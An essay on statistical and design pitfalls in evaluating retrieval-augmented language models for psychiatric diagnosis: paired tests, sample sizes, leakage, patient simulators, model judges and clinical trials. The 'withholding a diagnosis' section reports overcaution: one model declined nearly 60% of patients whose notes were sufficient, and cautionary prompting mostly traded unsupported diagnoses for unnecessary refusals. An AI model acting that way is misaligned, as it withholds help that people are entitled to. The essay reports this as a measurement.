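z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (20 − 14) / √34 = 1.03.

If retrieval had no effect, a z-score beyond about 1.96 in either direction would occur only 5% of the time. A z-score of 1.03 has a p-value of 0.30, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time.

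This formula is an approximation. The exact calculation adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.39, but it tends to be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Here that gives 0.39 − 0.08 = 0.31. They found the test's false-positive rate never exceeded the intended 5% in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs.

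An interval is more informative than the p-value. The standard error of the gain, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of n patients to another, is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 36/200) / 200 = 2.9 points.

The approximate 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or −2.7 to +8.7 points, so the result is compatible with either moderate harm or a large benefit.

The same 3-point gain would be much stronger evidence if six diagnoses had improved and none had got worse, with a mid-p value of 0.016. A paper should therefore report the two counts, b and c, or better still each patient's result, as well as the two accuracy figures.

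McNemar's test works only for answers that are either right or wrong. For macro-F1 or a composite score, one can draw 200 patients at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and score both versions on that sample. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the difference between the scores varies. Each draw has to use the same patients for both versions to keep the advantage of pairing.

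The team should also choose one main measure in advance. LingxiDiagBench reports 11 classification measures for 13 models, which allows 143 comparisons between the phased interview with and without retrieval. If retrieval had no effect, about seven would still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, on average.

### How many patients it takes

The number of patients needed depends on the size of the gain and on how often retrieval changes the outcome. Let d be the true gain and s the share of patients whose result changes in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, a test needs roughly

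n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s / d²

patients. The 0.84 comes from the 80% requirement. In the example, s is 34/200, or 0.17, and d is 0.03, so n is 7.84 × 0.17 / 0.0009, or about 1,500. If 30% of the results changed instead of 17%, it would take about 2,600.

Because d is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of patients needed. With the same share of changes, detecting a gain of 10 points would take only about 130 patients. A test with 200 patients can therefore detect large gains, but not the gains of 2 or 3 points that most of the psychiatric comparisons report.

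When a model interviews each of 200 patients five times, the repetition reduces the noise from its random choices, but the 1,000 results still cover only 200 people's illnesses. The right approach is to average the five results for each patient and treat that average as one observation.

### When a gain appears in one dataset but not the other

Suppose that in a second test, with 200 synthetic patients, retrieval corrects 26 diagnoses and spoils 10. The gain is 8 points, with a z of 2.67 and a p-value of about 0.008. The earlier example, with 200 real-record patients, had a gain of 3 points and a p-value of 0.30. These two results do not establish that retrieval helps with synthetic patients but not with real ones.

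That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the gains, which is

z = (gain₁ − gain₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The gains of 8 and 3 points each have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so for the difference between them z = (8 − 3) / 4.1 = 1.2 and p is 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +13 points, so the two datasets may well have the same true gain.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out this mistake in *the difference* (2005), and his later post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives a more extreme example. Two identical experiments could easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, even though the first looks like no evidence and the second looks like strong evidence. The results are 1.53 standard errors apart, but the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each result, so the difference is only about 1.1 of its own standard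 errors.

The mistake also occurs in well-known research. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which the hormone oxytocin significantly changed how people played a game of trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not a game of pure risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

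Testing a difference in gains takes more data than testing a gain, because both gains are uncertain. To detect a 3-point difference with the same 17% of results changing, a study needs about 3,000 patients in each dataset:

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.17 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,000.

LingxiDiagBench has only 1,709 real cases, but synthetic patients are easy to generate and can make up for some of the shortfall. With 16,000 synthetic patients, about 1,630 real-record patients would be enough to test Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of retrieval is "data-dependent". They therefore have just about enough real cases, if they can run all the interviews and set aside no more than about 80 cases for other purposes.

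The gains may still differ even if the difference between them fails the test. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* points out that trials are rarely large enough to detect such differences, so a negative result can give a false sense of consistency. In the example, the interval from −3 to +13 points is compatible with a gain from retrieval that is 13 points larger with synthetic patients.

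### Looking for leaks

A store of past cases should exclude the test patients. If it was built before they were set aside, each test patient's closest match is their own record, which includes the diagnosis.

Test data can also leak less obviously through anything else the team derives from the records. A graph of distinguishing features, an invented patient history or an example in the prompt can contain information about the test patients even after the team deletes their records from the store. The team therefore has to split the data before creating any of these, and should split it by patient so that all of one person's visits are in the same set.

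Mohammadi and colleagues divided their 320 source cases into three groups before a language model wrote any patient profiles. They used one group to validate the simulator, one to develop the system and one to test it. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the system ranked the right disorder first for 83.0% of the development patients but only 60.5% of the 81 test patients. This drop doesn't show that the team tuned the system too closely to the development cases, because the test patients had a wider range of disorders and the plain model's score also fell, from 73.6% to 51.9%. The system's advantage over the plain model stayed at about 9 points. Comparing the development score of one with the test score of the other would not have measured this advantage, because the scores would have come from different patients.

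Near-duplicates require a separate search. The team can compute the similarity between each test patient and every stored case, read the closest pairs, and remove those that describe the same person or the same generated story. A simple check is to copy the diagnosis of the closest stored case without using the language model. If this does almost as well as the full system, and its accuracy drops sharply once the closest pairs are removed, retrieval was probably finding duplicates.

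Test cases should also come from a source outside the store. In KlinikeBench, clinicians chose many of the patients' symptoms from two public databases that link diseases to their features, then added details of their own. A system that searches either database would therefore have an unfair advantage on these cases. Similarly, if the writers of the test cases worked from a guideline such as ICD-11, the store could use a textbook by other authors, although all descriptions of a disease overlap to some extent.

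### Hiding the diagnosis, and changing the patient

The patient simulator shouldn't have access to the diagnosis, but in LingxiDiagBench it does. Mohammadi and colleagues removed the diagnosis label and gave the simulator a list of facts, each marked as coming from the source case, an elaboration based on the diagnosis, or the patient's invented personal background. The simulator offers some facts unprompted and gives others only in reply to a direct question.

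Two psychology experts interviewed 30 of these patients and 30 simulated directly from the raw cases. They noted excessive disclosure in 3 interviews with the new patients and 11 with the others. Their first diagnosis was the intended one for 29 of the new patients and 24 of the others. That improvement could be due to better acting or to the elaborations, which may have made each patient a clearer example of the disorder. Because the facts are labeled, a researcher could check whether retrieval still helps when the decisive fact came from the original case.

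Repeating the test with another patient simulator shows whether the gain depends on how one model simulates the patient. Fang, Li and colleagues tested eight doctor models with four patient simulators on 50 tasks. The ranking of the doctor models stayed broadly similar, but when Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the patient, the lead changed from GPT-6-astra to a tie between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

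The retrieval gain may change between simulators even if the ranking doesn't, because the gain is a small difference between two versions of one model. It therefore has to be measured again with each simulator. Li and colleagues found that MRD-RAG's gain was about the same with both of their simulators, which is encouraging.

### Deciding which answers are right

For real records, the judgement of clinicians who don't know the model's answer is a better reference than the chart diagnosis. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) took 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and had two psychiatrists independently make a diagnosis from each one. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements without knowing who had given which answer. The researchers didn't use the hospital's own diagnoses because its doctors had met the patients and might have relied on something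 the notes didn't mention.

When both psychiatrists thought a note contained enough information, they chose the same full diagnostic code for 80% of patients and the same broad diagnostic group for 90%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about which depressive or psychotic disorder a patient had. A 3-point gain on full codes could come from matching one psychiatrist's preferences, so it is worth checking whether the gain also appears for broad groups.

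When experts review a transcript that the system produced, they can judge only what the interview brought out. If nobody asked about an illness, the experts and the system may both miss it, and only a separate interview by a clinician would reveal the error.

The results also need to be broken down by disease, because an average hides differences between diseases. In Presacan and colleagues' tests, accuracy was about 75% for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia but below 10% for manic episodes, which are coded separately. In some of those errors, the model may have answered "bipolar disorder" when the reference diagnosis was a single manic episode.

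An overall gain in accuracy can also hide harm. Suppose that 5 of the 14 patients who were diagnosed correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it had bipolar disorder, and that most of the 20 corrected cases involved telling anxiety apart from mixed anxiety and depression. Accuracy would be up by 3 points, but few psychiatrists would call the system better. Before the test, the team should list the conditions that a doctor must not miss, such as mania, psychosis and a high risk of suicide, and then count how often the system misses them with and without retrieval. Only 45 of the 157 studies that Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed included a formal safety evaluation.

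Retrieval could also improve the assessment without changing the diagnosis. In KlinikeBench, Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks, but it also asked every required question and correctly completed every required action in only 29.4%. For a model this accurate, most of the remaining benefit may come from a more complete assessment, because guidelines list the questions and tests that models tend to skip.

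### Willingness to withhold a diagnosis

Sometimes the right answer is to withhold a diagnosis because there isn't enough evidence yet. Safe-Psych, a benchmark by Presacan and colleagues, gives the model each note in up to five parts, from the presenting symptoms to other relevant illnesses. After each part, the model can diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest point at which the evidence was sufficient, and both judged that about 9% of the notes never reached it.

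Even when they were given the complete notes and allowed to decline, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Gemma-3-27B did so for over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Telling models to be careful mostly replaced unsupported diagnoses with unnecessary refusals.

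A test of retrieval should report both error rates with and without the retrieved text, because retrieval could make a model more cautious or more hasty.

Mohammadi and colleagues' results suggest that retrieval can help a diagnoser withhold a diagnosis when appropriate. The researchers had 101 adult volunteers in Iran each talk to one of two interviewers. Two psychologists read the transcripts, proposed a diagnosis for 43 people and withheld one for the other 58. Both diagnosers then read all 101 transcripts.

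| | Plain model | Agent with ICD-11 lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Same first diagnosis as the psychologists (43 people) | 26 | 29 |
| Also withheld a diagnosis (58 people) | 27 | 39 |

The agent was right about 3 more people than the plain model on the first measure and 12 more on the second. A test limited to patients with a confirmed disorder would have missed most of this improvement. The agent's instructions and report format also differed from the plain model's, so we can't attribute the gain to the lookup alone. Still, the participants were real people, many with no clear disorder, so they probably resemble the users of a public chatbot more closely than a benchmark full of psychiatric patients does.

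### What a model judge can and can't score

Researchers often have a language model grade the answers because clinicians are expensive. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Rwandan study by Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), a clinician's rating cost about $9 per answer and the most expensive model's cost about 12 cents. However, a model's rating may not measure the same thing as a clinician's.

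Rated interview quality seems to measure something other than diagnostic performance. LingxiDiagBench reports a correlation of 0.43 between the two, so differences in rated quality account for less than a fifth of the variation in diagnostic performance (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

Williams and colleagues had five models and six clinicians rate answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers on 11 criteria. The best model judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, matched the clinicians on four. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored too leniently and GPT-5 too harshly. The model judges found essentially no demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although clinicians found some. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the clinicians' ratings, so agreement among model judges is weak evidence that they are right.

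They found that when an answer was longer by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher rating rose 3.4-fold with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge but only 1.2-fold with the clinicians. Retrieval can change answer length a great deal. In Vollmer and colleagues' guideline test, it cut the length nearly in half. A judge that rates longer answers higher would therefore understate the benefit of retrieval when it shortens answers and overstate it when it lengthens them.

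More recent evidence also gives reason to doubt model judges. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on German hospital documents. Replacing the experts with a model judge changed the winner in 42% of the comparisons between two texts. Depending on the model and prompt, the model judges caught between 13% and 90% of clinical errors. Swapping the order of the two texts reversed some judges' choices in up to a third of comparisons.

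LLM judges do better on narrow tasks with explicit rules. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93% agreement with physicians when a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks. It is reasonable to have a model decide whether "major depression" and "depressive episode" name the same disorder, but much less reasonable to have it decide whether an interview was thorough.

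Even a small bias in the judge can produce a false gain. Suppose the system is wrong for half the patients both with and without retrieval, but the judge accepts 11% of the wrong answers with retrieval and only 5% without it, because the answers with retrieval quote official criteria. The measured gain is 0.5 × (11% − 5%) = 3 points, although accuracy has not improved. A team can catch this by having clinicians check a sample of answers from each version, without knowing which is which, and then comparing the judge's error rates between the two. Zhao, Miao and colleagues found that only 15 of the 41 studies with model judges took any steps against bias.

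### From records to a clinic

If the gain remains after these checks on real records, the next step is a silent test, in which the system runs on new patients but the people treating them don't see its output. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes such a study in Rwanda. Community health workers record their ordinary consultations, a model later reads the transcripts and proposes diagnoses and a plan, and independent doctors assess both the health workers' decisions and the model's. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* confirms that the health workers never see the output, so it can't affect care.

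Unlike old records, new patients' cases can't have been in the model's training data, and nobody has removed the messy ones. The team can give the same transcripts to both versions of the system, which keeps the comparison paired. But a silent test of this kind, like any static test, can't show whether retrieval improves the questions the system asks. Testing that requires patients to talk to the system themselves, as they did with AMIE in Boston. Each patient can sensibly complete only one such interview, so the team would have to assign patients at random to one version or the other.

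The next check is whether clinicians make better decisions with the system. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) compares health workers' plans for the same patients before and after help from a model. It evaluates the plans using those of physicians who saw the same patients, blinded ratings, and laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. There is no laboratory test for depression, so an independent interview by a psychiatrist would have to be used instead.

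Randomised trials in routine care have also begun to show better decisions by clinicians, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Such trials usually compare a whole system with ordinary care. To measure what retrieval adds, a trial would need to give one group of clinicians the model with retrieval and another the model without it.

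Reporting guidelines exist for several of these stages. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models for health care, CHART (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small-scale use of an AI system by clinicians. These guidelines help readers see what a team did, but a team can report everything properly without having run a control with random text.

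Few retrieval systems have been tested beyond offline studies, which made up 140 of the 157 studies in Zhao, Miao and colleagues' review. A separate trial of retrieval may not be worthwhile for a gain of 3 percentage points. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83% in an unpaired trial would take about 2,600 patients in each group, and more if the trial assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. A hospital could reasonably choose a retrieval method using records and silent tests, and save the trial for testing whether the complete system helps patients.
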